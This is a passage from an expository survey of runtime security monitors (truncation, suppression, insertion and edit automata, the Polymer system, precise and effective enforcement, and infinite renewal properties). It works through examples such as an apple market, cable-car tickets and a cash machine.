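The second query, made after an insertion, corresponds to the rule that inserting leaves the target's action in the input. One policy in the 2004 report closely resembles the mail program's relaxed rule. It displays a warning before the first network connection a program opens after opening a file. When the program tries to connect, *query* returns an insertion that shows the warning. The policy then records that it has warned the user, and the second *query* allows the connection.

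Polymer needs several ways to suppress a call because a Java program often uses the value that a call returns. In the 2004 version, suppressing a call always raised an exception. The replacement suggestion, which came later, lets the target continue as if the call had worked. For example, when the email program retrieves the subject of a suspicious message, one policy uses a replacement to return the subject with "SPAM:" in front.

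A monitor that hides a suppressed action from the program may also have to change the results of later actions. Ligatti describes a policy that suppresses writes to a file until the contents meet some condition, such as including a copyright notice. If the program reads the file in the meantime, the policy has to return the contents as they would be if the writes had happened, so it must keep its own record of every pending write.

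Polymer also generates an action called "done" when the target program terminates, and a policy can respond by inserting a last action, such as closing a log file.

### Combining monitors that edit

Two halting monitors can run side by side without interfering, but monitors that edit can undo each other's changes. Suppose one monitor inserts a Warn before the mail program's first Send after a FileRead, and another suppresses every Warn because the owner is giving a presentation. If the suppressing monitor runs first, the other adds a Warn afterwards, and if it runs second, it removes the inserted Warn and the message goes out without one. Neither order satisfies both rules, although dropping the Send would. Bauer and colleagues recognised the general problem in 2002, noting that editing monitors can safely run one after another if they deal with separate sets of actions, but that this is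 not generally the case.

Polymer lets one policy query others and combine their suggestions before any of them takes effect. Its most common combination applies two policies together. If either suggests an insertion, Polymer carries that out first, and if both do, it starts with the first policy's. Otherwise it follows the suggestion that interferes more with the program. From least to most interference, the order is irrelevant, OK, replace, exception, halt. If the two policies suggest different return values, the program gets an exception.

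Inserted calls go through the monitor too, so one policy can reject what another inserts. A policy can also react to its own insertions. If it responds to a call by inserting the same call, it will loop forever and the target will never continue. Polymer includes a filter that hides chosen actions from a policy to prevent such loops.

### What Polymer costs

Bauer and colleagues tested Polymer on Pooka, an email program of about 50,000 lines, with a policy of about 1,800 lines that combined many smaller policies. Among other things, the policy restricted network connections and prompted the user to confirm the recipients of outgoing mail. They did not have to read or change Pooka's source code. They reported that the added delay was rarely noticeable, though they had no precise measurement because Pooka spends so much time interacting with the user.

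They timed the parts of the system separately on a server with two 2.2 GHz processors. Rewriting all 28,742 methods in Java's standard libraries, which a user has to do only once, took 107 seconds. Loading one of the target's classes took 12 milliseconds, twice the normal time, even when the class had no methods for the tool to rewrite. Passing control to a policy and back took about 0.62 milliseconds, which they described as very low.

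The last figure comes from a test in the 2004 report, which timed how long a program took to open a network socket:

| Set-up | Time |
|---|---|
| Without Polymer | 35.74 ms |
| With Polymer, but no policy for this action | 36.36 ms |
| With a policy that allows everything | 38.64 ms |

Polymer therefore added less than 2 percent to the time taken to open a socket when no policy applied, and about 8 percent with the simplest possible policy. These percentages are small because opening a socket is slow. Bauer and colleagues noted that opening a file for writing takes roughly a millisecond, so the same 0.62 milliseconds would increase that time by more than half, before the policy did any work of its own.

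## What counts as enforcing a property

All four kinds of monitor turn the sequence that the target proposes into an output sequence. Whether a monitor *enforces* a property depends on the requirements on that output, and Ligatti and colleagues started from two principles. *Soundness* means that every output sequence satisfies the property. *Transparency* means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any execution that already satisfies the property.

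Soundness is easy to define exactly, but transparency is harder because there are several possible definitions of when an execution has kept its meaning. The definition chosen determines which properties a monitor can enforce.

Let *M*(σ) be the complete output of a monitor *M* when the target proposes σ. In their 2003 paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker considered only finite executions. They assumed that a computer can decide whether any given execution is valid, and that the empty execution satisfies every property because a program that has not started has not broken a rule. The same assumptions apply below, except that we briefly consider infinite executions.

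### Soundness alone

A monitor *conservatively enforces* a property *P* when it is sound:

> for every σ, *M*(σ) ∈ *P*.

Nothing here connects the output to the input. Consider a silent monitor, which never lets the target act. Its output is always the empty execution, so it conservatively enforces every property that the empty execution satisfies, including liveness properties such as the file-closing rule, but nobody could use the target. (For "never terminate", which the empty execution violates, even the silent monitor is unsound.)

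Bauer and colleagues introduced the term "conservative enforcement" in 2002 for monitors that enforce a stricter rule than the one the owner cares about. They had no term for anything between that and leaving every valid execution untouched. Their automaton for the apple market holds back half of each purchase until the other half arrives, so they could say only that it enforced its policy conservatively. The silent monitor, which never sells any apples, also enforces that policy conservatively.

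### Precise enforcement

On the strictest reading of transparency, the monitor must not interfere with a valid execution at any step. A monitor *precisely enforces* *P* when

> for every σ, *M*(σ) ∈ *P*, and
>
> for every σ ∈ *P* and every finite prefix *w* of σ, *M*(*w*) = *w*.

The second condition requires the monitor to pass on each action of a valid execution before it reads the next. The silent monitor fails this condition if any valid execution contains an action. The market automaton also fails, because it emits nothing when an honest customer has taken three apples but not yet paid.

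Ligatti and colleagues considered precise enforcement the right standard when delaying an action would change what the program does. A delay usually has this effect in interactive programs, which often need an action to return a value before they can continue. For example, if a monitor holds back a request to read a file, the program may never reach the later action that would have shown the request to be harmless.

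### Why precise enforcement covers only safety properties

If the target can produce every possible sequence of its actions and can stop at any point, all four automata precisely enforce the same properties, namely the safety properties. This holds even though an edit automaton can do much more than halt the target.

The file-closing rule shows why the extra moves don't help. When the target proposes an "open", accepting and halting both fail, as they do for Schneider's monitors. Bauer and colleagues extended the argument to the new moves. The monitor can repair the bad prefix by inserting something first or suppressing the "open", but the target may go on to close the file, in which case the monitor has altered a valid execution.

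In the general proof, let *M* precisely enforce *P*, and let *w* be any invalid finite execution. The target may stop after *w*, so by soundness *M*(*w*) is valid and therefore differs from *w*. Suppose *w* has a valid continuation *w*τ. Since *w* is then a prefix of a valid execution, precise enforcement requires *M*(*w*) to equal *w*, which is a contradiction. So no invalid finite execution has a valid continuation. This is the no-repair condition from Schneider's proof, and it is the same as safety when all executions are finite.

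If every finite prefix of an infinite execution σ is valid, the monitor outputs each one unchanged, so its complete output is σ. Soundness then requires σ to be valid. Every invalid infinite execution must therefore have an invalid finite prefix, which is Schneider's finite-rejection condition.

Conversely, for any safety property, a security automaton with one state for each valid finite execution accepts exactly the executions that satisfy the property. Run as a truncation automaton, it precisely enforces the property. The other three automata can do the same, since they can also accept actions and halt the program.

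The first half of the proof doesn't depend on the moves of a particular automaton, so it applies to any monitor that has to act without knowing what the target will do next. It does assume that the target might stop after *w*. If the owner knows that the target never stops there, the monitor can let *w* through, and it can precisely enforce some properties that aren't safety properties.

### Effective enforcement

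Different sequences of actions can have the same effect. Ligatti and colleagues gave several examples. On some systems, closing a file twice in a row has the same effect as closing it once. Opening a network socket and then sending data through it may be equivalent to a single action that does both. The order in which a program opens two files may not matter.

They therefore let whoever analyses a system specify which executions are *semantically equivalent*, written σ ≅ τ. Every execution must be equivalent to itself, the relation must hold in both directions, and two executions that are equivalent to a third must be equivalent to each other. The property must also treat equivalent executions alike:

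> if σ ≅ τ, then σ ∈ *P* ⇔ τ ∈ *P*.

A monitor *effectively enforces* *P* when

> for every σ, *M*(σ) ∈ *P*, and
>
> for every σ ∈ *P*, *M*(σ) ≅ σ.

Only the complete output has to be equivalent to the input, so the monitor may delay actions. The market automaton meets this definition if taking apples and then paying is equivalent to paying and then taking them.

Whether a monitor effectively enforces a property depends heavily on which executions count as equivalent. In another of their examples, a program can only open and close a login window. The first action must close the window, and the program may then open and close it again any number of times. Apart from the empty execution, the valid executions are "close", "close, open, close" and so on, all of which count as equivalent to "close". This is not a safety property, because "close, open" is invalid but a further "close" repairs it.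 Yet a truncation automaton effectively enforces it by accepting the first action if it is "close" and then halting the target. Even if the program was going to reopen and close the window five more times, the definition treats the single "close" as preserving the meaning of its execution.

An even looser equivalence would make all valid executions equivalent. The silent monitor would then effectively enforce every property, since its empty output is valid and hence equivalent to every valid input. *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009) proved that some equivalence makes any reasonable property enforceable. A property is reasonable in this sense if the empty execution satisfies it and a computer can check it on finite executions.

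A claim that a monitor effectively enforces a property is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which executions count as equivalent. For their general results they preferred plain equality, which requires the output for a valid execution to match the input exactly, though possibly after a delay. Under equality, the silent monitor cannot enforce any property that has a nonempty valid execution, and the results do not depend on a judgement about which executions mean the same.

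For a particular system, though, a modest equivalence can be easy to justify. The next two examples use one to show what a monitor gains when it can drop or add actions.

### A login the monitor can drop

Suppose a system has two actions, *ulogin* for an unauthenticated login and *alogin* for an authenticated one. Ligatti and colleagues consider the policy that users who want to log in must use an authenticated login. One way to formalize this is to require an alogin somewhere after every ulogin. The sequence "ulogin" is then invalid, and "ulogin, alogin" is valid.

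An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone, but two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one. So we call two valid executions equivalent when they contain the same number of authenticated logins.

A suppression automaton can effectively enforce this policy by dropping every ulogin and accepting every alogin. Its output is valid because it contains only alogins, and it has as many alogins as the input.

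A truncation automaton fails as soon as the target attempts a ulogin as its first action. If the automaton accepts the ulogin, the target may stop there and leave an invalid execution. If the automaton halts the target, the target may have been about to log in properly, and the empty output lacks the alogin.

It takes more work to rule out an insertion automaton, which could respond to the ulogin by inserting an alogin. Ligatti and colleagues objected that the target's own alogin might still follow, which would make two where the input had one. But the automaton could avoid this by halting straight after the insertion. Comparing three inputs closes that gap:

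| Target proposes | Valid? | What the output needs |
|---|---|---|
| ulogin | No | Any valid sequence |
| ulogin, alogin | Yes | One alogin |
| ulogin, alogin, alogin | Yes | Two alogins |

Whatever the automaton inserts beforehand, it cannot accept the ulogin, because the target may stop there and the output would end with a ulogin that has no alogin after it. It therefore has to halt, perhaps after inserting something. But then its output is the same for all three inputs, and a single output cannot contain both exactly one alogin and exactly two. (In practice, the monitor may not be able to insert an alogin at all, because it doesn't have the user's password.)

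The suppression automaton succeeds because the action it drops is suspicious at the time and turns out to be unnecessary whenever the execution is valid.

### A ticket the monitor can show

The reverse case is a ticket policy for San Francisco's cable cars. A passenger who boards must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and may board only once. Showing the ticket a second time is redundant but allowed. For example, "show driver, board, show conductor" is equivalent to "board, show conductor".

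An insertion automaton can effectively enforce this policy. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the automaton inserts "show driver" and then accepts "board". If the passenger shows a ticket later, the inserted action was redundant, and the output is equivalent to the input. If the passenger never shows one, the insertion turns an invalid input into a valid output. When a passenger tries to board a second time, the automaton halts.

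A truncation automaton cannot handle a passenger who boards before showing a ticket. If it accepts the "board" action, the passenger may take no further action and so travel without showing a ticket. If it halts, it may stop a passenger who was about to show one.

A suppression automaton has the same difficulty. It cannot accept "board", and if it drops the action, it cannot put it back when the passenger shows a ticket. For the valid input "board, show driver", it can output at most "show driver", which is not equivalent to the input because the passenger never gets on.

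As with the login, the insertion may be unrealistic, since a real monitor would need a ticket to show. The insertion automaton works here because the policy may require the action it adds, and the passenger can repeat that action without harm.

### The hierarchy

Suppression and insertion automata can do everything a truncation automaton can, so they effectively enforce at least as many properties. The login policy shows that suppression automata enforce some properties that insertion automata cannot, and the ticket policy shows the reverse, so neither kind is stronger than the other. An edit automaton can both suppress and insert actions, so it can enforce both policies.

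Of the four kinds of automata, only edit automata can enforce the apple market policy, which allows taking apples and paying for them only if the customer does both. When a customer takes three apples, a suppression automaton can't accept the action, because the customer may leave without paying. It can't drop the action either, because the customer may be about to pay.

An insertion automaton fails when the customer pays before taking the apples. It could insert "take(3)" and then accept the payment, which completes a purchase in the output. If the customer then takes the three apples, accepting the new "take(3)" would begin a second purchase. The automaton therefore has to halt, and it loses the next valid purchase the customer makes.

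With the equivalences described above, the results are as follows.

| Property | Truncation | Suppression | Insertion | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Send after FileRead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Login window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authenticated login | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cable-car ticket | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple market | No | No | No | Yes |

The hierarchy therefore has two branches, where "<" means "enforces strictly fewer properties than":

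> truncation < suppression < edit
>
> truncation < insertion < edit

This picture depends on an equivalence that recognises redundant or reordered actions. Under plain equality, with finite executions, suppression automata can enforce only the safety properties, the same as truncation automata. A suppression automaton cannot add actions, so once it drops one, its output is shorter than its input and the two cannot be equal.

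Insertion automata keep only a small advantage under plain equality. They can add an action early only if every valid way for the target to continue has that action next. For example, a property might allow the target either to do nothing or to do *a* exactly twice. When the target proposes its first *a*, an insertion automaton can insert "*a*, *a*" and halt, because only one valid execution starts with *a*. If two did, the output would be wrong for at least one of them.

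When executions are finite, an edit automaton can effectively enforce every property, even under plain equality, by dropping actions and putting the same ones back once they are known to be valid.

### Schneider's remark about substitution

In a footnote to his 2000 paper, Schneider called replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one "not materially different" from terminating the target. Whether he was right depends on the definition of enforcement.

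Schneider was right under precise enforcement, as long as the target can produce any sequence. Neither substitution nor any other kind of editing then extends the range of enforceable properties beyond safety. His analysis used essentially this standard, since his monitors had to let every valid execution run without interference.

The login policy is a counterexample under effective enforcement. Suppose the system also has an action *skip* that has no effect, so adding or removing it always gives an equivalent execution. A monitor that replaces every ulogin with *skip* then produces an execution equivalent to the suppression automaton's. It therefore effectively enforces the policy, which no monitor that can only halt can do.

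Under plain equality, Schneider's remark still holds if the monitor must immediately replace each forbidden step with one different step. The output then differs from the input at that position, so the monitor can never make such a substitution in response to a valid execution. The remark no longer holds if the monitor can temporarily use a harmless step and emit the original later, because the monitor is then editing in the full sense.

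Even where he was right, the remark concerns only which properties a monitor can enforce. For someone using the mail program, losing one message is obviously different from having the whole program stop.

### What happens to invalid executions

All three definitions require only that the output for an invalid execution be valid. When the mail program proposed "FileRead, Send, Warn, Send", the four automata produced outputs of one to five actions. Yet all four precisely enforce the rule about warnings, because they pass on every valid execution unchanged.

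Bauer and colleagues suggested ranking one such monitor above another if it accepts more executions. If both accept the same executions, the monitor with the smaller average *edit distance* between input and output ranks higher. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other.

In the mail example, the edit distance is three for the truncation automaton, one for the suppression and insertion automata, and two for the edit automaton. By this measure, the suppression automaton did better on this input than the edit automaton, even though it lost a message and the edit automaton delivered both. Edit distance gives every action equal weight, but an owner may consider some actions more important than others.

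Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, pointed out a related difference between the edit automata that people can write and those that the theorems construct. In the apple market example, if a customer takes apples and then does something other than pay, the automaton that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker designed emits a warning and halts. The automaton from their general proof outputs only the longest valid prefix of an invalid input, so it emits no warning. Both effectively enforce the policy, so the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

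Bielova and Massacci later objected that the theory requires a good output for a bad execution but does not limit how much the monitor may change the execution. Their example was a hospital's procedure for dispensing drugs. If one doctor forgets a required entry and nothing can repair the omission, an automaton that outputs the longest valid prefix would stop all later requests by all doctors for all drugs, because they come after the point where the execution became invalid. A hand-written edit automaton could drop the faulty request and let the others through, but under the theory's definitions it would be no better.

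## Holding actions back until they are known to be valid

Edit automata can effectively enforce every property of finite executions because they can suppress an action and emit it later. Ligatti and colleagues proved this in 2003 with a single design that works for any such property. We can call this design the *buffering monitor*.

### The buffering monitor

The monitor records every action the target proposes and buffers those not yet emitted. When the target proposes an action *a*, the monitor tests whether the whole sequence so far, including *a*, satisfies the property.

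- If the sequence is invalid, the monitor suppresses *a* and adds it to the end of the buffer.
- If the sequence is valid, the monitor emits the contents of the buffer in order, then *a*, and empties the buffer.

The table follows the monitor as it enforces the rule that the target must close every file it opens.

| Target proposes | Sequence so far | Emitted | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
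| open | Invalid | nothing | open |
| read | Invalid | nothing | open, read |
| close | Valid | open, read, close | empty |
| open | Invalid | nothing | open |

If the target stops at this point, the output is "open, read, close". The second "open" never takes effect, so the target leaves no file open.

After each step, the monitor has emitted the longest valid prefix of what the target has proposed. This is true at the start because the empty execution is valid. If the next action makes the sequence invalid, the monitor suppresses it, and the longest valid prefix stays the same. If the action makes the sequence valid, the monitor releases the buffer and has then emitted the whole sequence. The output is therefore always valid. If the complete input is valid, it is its own longest valid prefix, so the monitor emits all of it unchanged.

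The proof requires the empty execution to be valid because the monitor might otherwise have no valid prefix to emit. It also requires that a computer can decide whether any given finite sequence is valid, since the monitor makes this test at every step. The result holds whether the property is a safety property, a liveness property or neither. It differs from the result for precise enforcement only because the monitor is allowed to delay actions.

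### Runs that never end

Ligatti and colleagues at first left out infinite executions, arguing that even web servers and operating systems eventually stop. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) included them in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, explaining that the earlier model had not accurately captured what real systems can do and had prevented any comparison with the established classes of safety and liveness properties.

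When the input is infinite, a monitor's output is the sequence of all the actions it ever emits, in order. If an infinite run σ has infinitely many valid prefixes, the buffering monitor keeps releasing its buffer and eventually emits every action, so its output is σ. If σ has only finitely many valid prefixes, the monitor emits the longest of them and holds back the remaining actions forever.

This can go wrong in two ways. A valid run may have only finitely many valid prefixes, and the monitor then withholds most of a run that it should have preserved. Or an invalid run may have infinitely many valid prefixes, and the monitor then emits the whole of it. An *infinite renewal property* is one for which neither happens:

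> for every infinite σ, σ ∈ *P* ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in *P*.

A valid infinite run may therefore become invalid, but it always becomes valid again. The definition puts no condition on finite runs. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can effectively enforce any infinite renewal property, under plain equality, if the empty run is valid and a computer can check the property on finite runs. The proof again uses the buffering monitor.

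Every safety property is an infinite renewal property. If an infinite run satisfies a safety property, all its prefixes do too, and if the run violates the property, every prefix beyond a certain point is invalid. The next table applies the definition to safety properties and to five other rules.

| Rule | Valid prefixes of a valid infinite run | Valid prefixes of an invalid infinite run | Infinite renewal? |
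|---|---|---|---|
| No Send after FileRead | All | Finitely many | Yes |
| Log out repeatedly and never open files | Infinitely many | Finitely many | Yes |
| Eventually audit | All from the first audit on | None | Yes |
| Always terminate | (No such run) | All | No |
| Never terminate | None | (No such run) | No |
| Close every opened resource | Sometimes only the empty one | Finitely many | No |

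Under the second rule, a finite run must be empty or end with a logout, an infinite run must contain infinitely many logouts, and no run may open a file. The rule is not a safety property, because adding a logout to the invalid run "browse" makes it valid. It is not a liveness property either, because no later action can make a run valid once it has opened a file. The buffering monitor holds each session's actions until the user logs out. If the target tries to open a file, the monitor emits nothing from then on.

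"Eventually audit" is a liveness property because it requires an audit somewhere in the run. It fails another of the theorem's conditions because the empty execution contains no audit. If the owner changes the rule to allow the target to take no actions, the monitor can enforce it by holding all actions until the first audit and passing on each later action immediately. If the target never performs an audit, none of its actions take effect.

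This monitor cannot enforce either rule about termination. Under "always terminate", every finite sequence is valid, so the monitor passes on each action as it comes and lets an endless run through. It would hold every action forever under "never terminate", because no finite sequence is valid.

The last rule is the most interesting failure, because it looks like something a monitor ought to be able to enforce. Write *o*₁ for opening the first resource and *c*₁ for closing it, and consider a target that always opens the next resource before it closes the previous one:

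> *o*₁, *o*₂, *c*₁, *o*₃, *c*₂, *o*₄, *c*₃, …

The target eventually closes every resource, so the infinite run is valid. But after the first action at least one resource is always open, so the only valid prefix is the empty one, and the buffering monitor never emits anything. A busy server whose connections always overlap behaves similarly.

### What no edit automaton can enforce

No other edit automaton does better on that run if the output must equal the input. The automaton must emit *o*₁ at some point, and once it has dealt with the target's current action, it will have emitted some non-empty prefix of the run. If the target then stops, a resource is left open. The automaton could avoid this only by supplying the rest of the infinite run itself, but its output would not match the input if the target had been about to close everything and finish.

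A looser equivalence does help here. Suppose two executions count as equivalent if they contain the same actions in the same order for each resource taken separately. A monitor can then keep one buffer per resource and release it when the target closes that resource. For the run above it emits

> *o*₁, *c*₁, *o*₂, *c*₂, *o*₃, *c*₃, …

which is valid at every release and equivalent to the input. Whether this equivalence is reasonable depends on the target. It would be a bad choice for a program that copies data from one file to another, since that program needs both files open at once.

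Under plain equality, a monitor can enforce almost no properties beyond the infinite renewal properties. Suppose a monitor effectively enforces *P* and always finishes processing one action before it reads the next. If σ is a valid infinite run, the monitor's output after each action is a valid prefix of σ, and these prefixes grow without limit, so σ has infinitely many valid prefixes. Conversely, if an infinite run σ has infinitely many valid prefixes, the monitor must emit each of them in full, in case the target stops there. Its total output is therefore σ, which is valid by soundness.

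The exception is a monitor that never finishes with an action because it inserts actions forever. For example, a rule might require a radio beacon either to stay silent or to send pulses forever. The infinite run of pulses is valid, but its only valid finite prefix is the empty one, so the rule is not an infinite renewal property. A monitor can still enforce it, because once the beacon tries to send its first pulse, the only valid continuation is endless pulses, which the monitor can insert itself. The output is always valid, and it equals the input if the beacon was going to send pulses forever.

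This works only when some finite prefix has exactly one valid continuation and the monitor can compute it. It is also a strange kind of monitoring, because from then on the monitor produces every action in place of the target. Ligatti and colleagues presented infinite renewal as a lower bound on what edit automata can enforce, and both this exception and looser equivalences allow them to enforce more.

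Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2009), in *Enforcement monitoring wrt. the safety-progress classification of properties*, reached the same boundary from a different starting point. They used an existing classification, which begins with a set of "good" finite sequences and sorts properties by how many of an infinite run's prefixes must be good:

- *safety*: all of them
- *guarantee*: at least one
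- *response*: infinitely many
- *persistence*: all but finitely many.

They identified the response properties as the ones a monitor can enforce. If the good sequences are also the valid finite executions, the response properties are exactly the infinite renewal properties.

A buffering monitor cannot enforce some persistence properties. Suppose the owner wants the target to eventually stop opening files, and a finite sequence is good unless its last action opens a file. A target that alternates forever between opening a file and browsing violates this rule, although half its prefixes are good. The monitor releases its buffer at each "browse" and so emits the entire invalid run. It cannot withhold the buffer at any of those points, because the target may have just opened its last file, which would make the run valid.

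The monitors in Falcone and colleagues' work can store an action, release the stored actions or halt the target. Halting does not extend the set of enforceable properties, but it is useful when the stored actions can no longer become valid. A monitor that can recognise this stops the target, whereas a monitor that only buffers would let it keep attempting actions that never take effect.

### What the delay costs

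In the file example, the monitor held back "read" until the target closed the file. A real program would probably wait for the contents and never reach "close". The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the target would propose the same sequence of actions whether or not the earlier ones had taken effect.

A cash machine illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it must write a log entry before and after dispensing money, so that a valid run consists of "log, dispense, log" repeated any number of times. The buffering monitor holds the first two actions and releases all three when the program proposes the second log entry. In theory, the output equals the input.

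But the program that controls the machine waits for the hardware to report whether the notes came out. If the monitor holds "dispense", no report arrives, the program never proposes the second entry, and the customer gets no money. The monitor could instead fabricate a report that the notes came out. The program would then log a payment that has not happened, and if the notes jam when the monitor releases "dispense", the log is false.

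The monitor can avoid the problem for this policy because every valid continuation of "log, dispense" begins with a log entry. It can hold back only the first entry. When the program proposes "dispense", the monitor emits the first entry, dispenses the money and immediately writes the second entry itself. It later suppresses the program's own second entry as redundant. This also satisfies the definition under plain equality, and the program gets a true report from the hardware. However, the monitor must be able to write the correct entry, and most policies don't determine the next action in this way.

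Ligatti, Bauer and Walker discussed limits of this kind in their 2009 article. One concerns actions that need an outside response, such as an email the target needs a reply to before it can continue. A monitor can hide a pending file write, as in Ligatti's example, because it can work out the file's contents, but it cannot work out what the email's recipient would reply.

Delay can also change the effect of an action that depends on time. An order to buy shares at the current price may go through at a different price if the monitor holds it for ten minutes, even though the sequence of actions is the same. A one-time login code may have expired by the time the monitor releases it. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues warned that a monitor in a real-time system may not finish its computation in time, and that it may be unable to insert an action that requires a password or secret key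 it doesn't have.

To buffer an action, a monitor must be able to suppress it without changing what the target does next, and to perform it later with the same effect. If the monitor cannot suppress "dispense" or cannot reproduce a login, the general construction does not work for a policy that requires delaying that action. A monitor that must answer each request before it receives the next cannot buffer at all.

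The output can also be invalid partway through a release. The monitor may have to emit "take(3)" and then "pay(3)", and the output is invalid between the two. This problem did not show in the 2003 rules, which let an automaton insert a whole sequence in one step, whereas the 2009 version emits one action at a time. In both versions, the definition of enforcement considers only the complete output. If the power fails halfway through the release, the customer has the apples but has not paid. The 2009 article notes that some releases need to be *atomic*, meaning that either all the actions take effect or none do, but the monitor's own rules do not provide this.

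Buffering seems most natural in databases, because users already expect a transaction to have no effect until it is complete. Ligatti and colleagues compared their market automaton to an intentions log, in which a database records planned changes before making them. The automaton suppresses a transaction's actions until the transaction succeeds, so either all of them take effect or none do. It can check that the actions leave the system in a consistent state before it emits them, and it cannot take them back afterwards, so a completed transaction is permanent. Databases also prevent simultaneous transactions from reading one another's unfinished work, but the automaton did not need to do this because it models only one customer.

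### Two monitors for one market

All of this concerns valid runs. As an exercise, Bielova and Massacci tried to use the 2003 theorem to prove that the apple-market automaton in the same paper enforces its policy. They failed, and in doing so discovered how much the treatment of invalid runs can vary.

*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* attributes part of the difficulty to the earlier paper's stating the market policy only in English. It therefore lists fifteen sequences and works out what the description implies for each, but three remain unclear. For example, if a customer pays for one apple, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes two, the description doesn't settle whether the first payment is still pending or the monitor should drop it.

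They then compared the published automaton with the buffering monitor that the theorem constructs. The table shows four of the sequences and the output they had expected from the English description.

| Customer proposes | Expected | Published automaton | Buffering monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
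| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | pay(2), take(2) | warn | nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(1), take(2), browse, pay(2) | warn, browse, warn, browse | warn, browse | nothing |

The first sequence is valid, and the two automata's outputs for it differ only in the order of the actions, which doesn't matter under the policy. For the other three sequences, the outputs differ from each other and from what Bielova and Massacci had expected.

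In the second sequence, the published automaton holds "take(1)". When the customer browses without paying, it emits a warning and discards both actions. As Bielova and Massacci read the published diagram, the warning ends only that purchase, and the automaton returns to its starting state. It then holds "pay(2)" and emits the completed purchase when "take(2)" arrives. The buffering monitor also holds "take(1)", but after "browse" no continuation can make the sequence valid, so it keeps everything that follows in the buffer, including an otherwise valid purchase of two apples. It also cannot issue a warning, because it can emit only actions that the customer has proposed, and a warning is not one of them.

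Both automata meet the definition if we count a warning as a valid output, but few shopkeepers would want to use the one the theorem constructs.

To describe the gap, Bielova and Massacci defined several classes of edit automata. A *late automaton* always outputs some prefix of its input, so it can delay actions but never change them. An *all-or-nothing automaton* is a late automaton that, at each step, either releases its entire buffer or suppresses the current action. The buffering monitor is an all-or-nothing automaton whose output is always the longest valid prefix of its input, a kind they called a "Ligatti automaton". The published market automaton isn't even a late automaton, because it issues warnings and reorders actions.

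They ended with two open challenges. The first was how the designer of a monitor can know that it enforces the intended policy. They offered a partial answer for policies that a finite state machine can describe. The designer marks some states as accepting. A finite run is valid if it ends in an accepting state, and an infinite run is valid if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Every such machine describes an infinite renewal property, but some infinite renewal properties require unlimited counting, which a finite state machine cannot do.

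An algorithm then converts the machine into a monitor with a queue. The monitor queues actions that lead to non-accepting states and releases the queue when an action leads to an accepting state. If the machine has no transition for an action, the monitor suppresses everything from then on. Its queue can grow without limit, but it has finitely many states, whereas the construction in the original proof has a separate state for every possible history. The designer can be sure the monitor enforces the policy, but it treats invalid runs exactly as the buffering monitor does.

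The second challenge was therefore whether the monitor fixes bad runs the way its owner wants. They wrote that under the existing theory, "the only available theoretical fix is amputation".

### What a bad run should become

The hospital example, in which one omission blocks all later drug requests, comes from Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti's *Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (2009). One response is to divide the run into smaller units. In later work on suppression, Bielova and Massacci considered *iterative* properties, under which a good run consists of repeated good rounds, such as one complete dispensing procedure after another. A monitor can then drop a faulty round and still let the next one through. In the market example, it would drop "take(1), browse" and emit the purchase of two apples. The published automaton does nearly the same, but here the behavior follows from a stated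 rule.

The approach needs a policy that divides neatly into rounds. Bielova and Massacci (2011) made a more general proposal in *Predictability of Enforcement*. They summed up soundness as "no bad traces slip out" and transparency as "no surprises on good traces", where a trace is an execution. They added a third demand, *predictability*, which means no surprises on bad input. If a bad trace differs only slightly from a good one, the monitor's outputs for the two should also be similar. They modelled this on continuity in calculus, where a small change in a function's input produces only a small change in its output.

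We can measure the difference with edit distance. Suppose a customer makes a hundred purchases of one apple each, taking each apple and then paying for it. This run is valid, so the buffering monitor emits all 200 actions. Now remove the first payment. The new run is at distance one from the original, but it begins "take(1), take(1)", which no later action can make valid, so the buffering monitor emits nothing. Removing one action from the input has changed the output by 200 actions. A monitor that drops only the unpaid apple emits the other 99 purchases, so its output changes by two actions.

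Every monitor is continuous under the textbook definition from calculus. Edit distances are whole numbers, so two different runs are always at least one apart, and the definition allows us to consider only changes smaller than one, which means no change at all. A useful definition has to limit how much the output may change when the input changes by one action, and someone has to choose that limit.

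Predictability isn't always desirable either. Suppose a bank transfer takes fifty steps and then a final confirmation. If the confirmation is missing, the monitor should discard all fifty steps, so changing one action in the input should change the output a lot. For policies like this, the owner wants the all-or-nothing behaviour that was unhelpful in the market.

Khoury and Tawbi's *corrective enforcement* takes a different approach, which is to specify what the monitor must preserve even in a bad run. Effective enforcement requires the output to be equivalent to the input only when the input is valid. In the version that Khoury and Tawbi (2015), in *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties*, developed, the requirement covers every input:

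> for every σ, *M*(σ) ∈ *P* and *M*(σ) ≅ σ.

Here the equivalence relation describes the part of the target's behaviour that the owner wants to keep, and the monitor corrects an invalid execution by replacing it with an equivalent valid one. Ligatti and colleagues instead required a property to treat equivalent executions alike, so a valid execution could never be equivalent to an invalid one.

In the market, we might call two executions equivalent if they contain the same completed purchases. The input "take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2)" contains one completed purchase, of two apples. The buffering monitor does not satisfy the definition because it emits nothing, while the published automaton does because its output contains the purchase. If we apply the same relation to bank transfers, a monitor may discard an unconfirmed transfer because it was never completed.

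An equivalence can be too rigid when the owner would accept an improvement on what the target proposed. *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies* (Khoury and Tawbi, 2011) therefore uses a *preorder*, a ranking of executions in which some pairs may be tied or unranked. The output must be valid and rank at least as high as the input. This gives the monitor more freedom, depending on the ranking. If executions with more completed purchases rank higher, a monitor could satisfy the definition by buying apples that nobody asked for. The designer has to make sure that the ranking doesn't count anything undesirable as an improvement.

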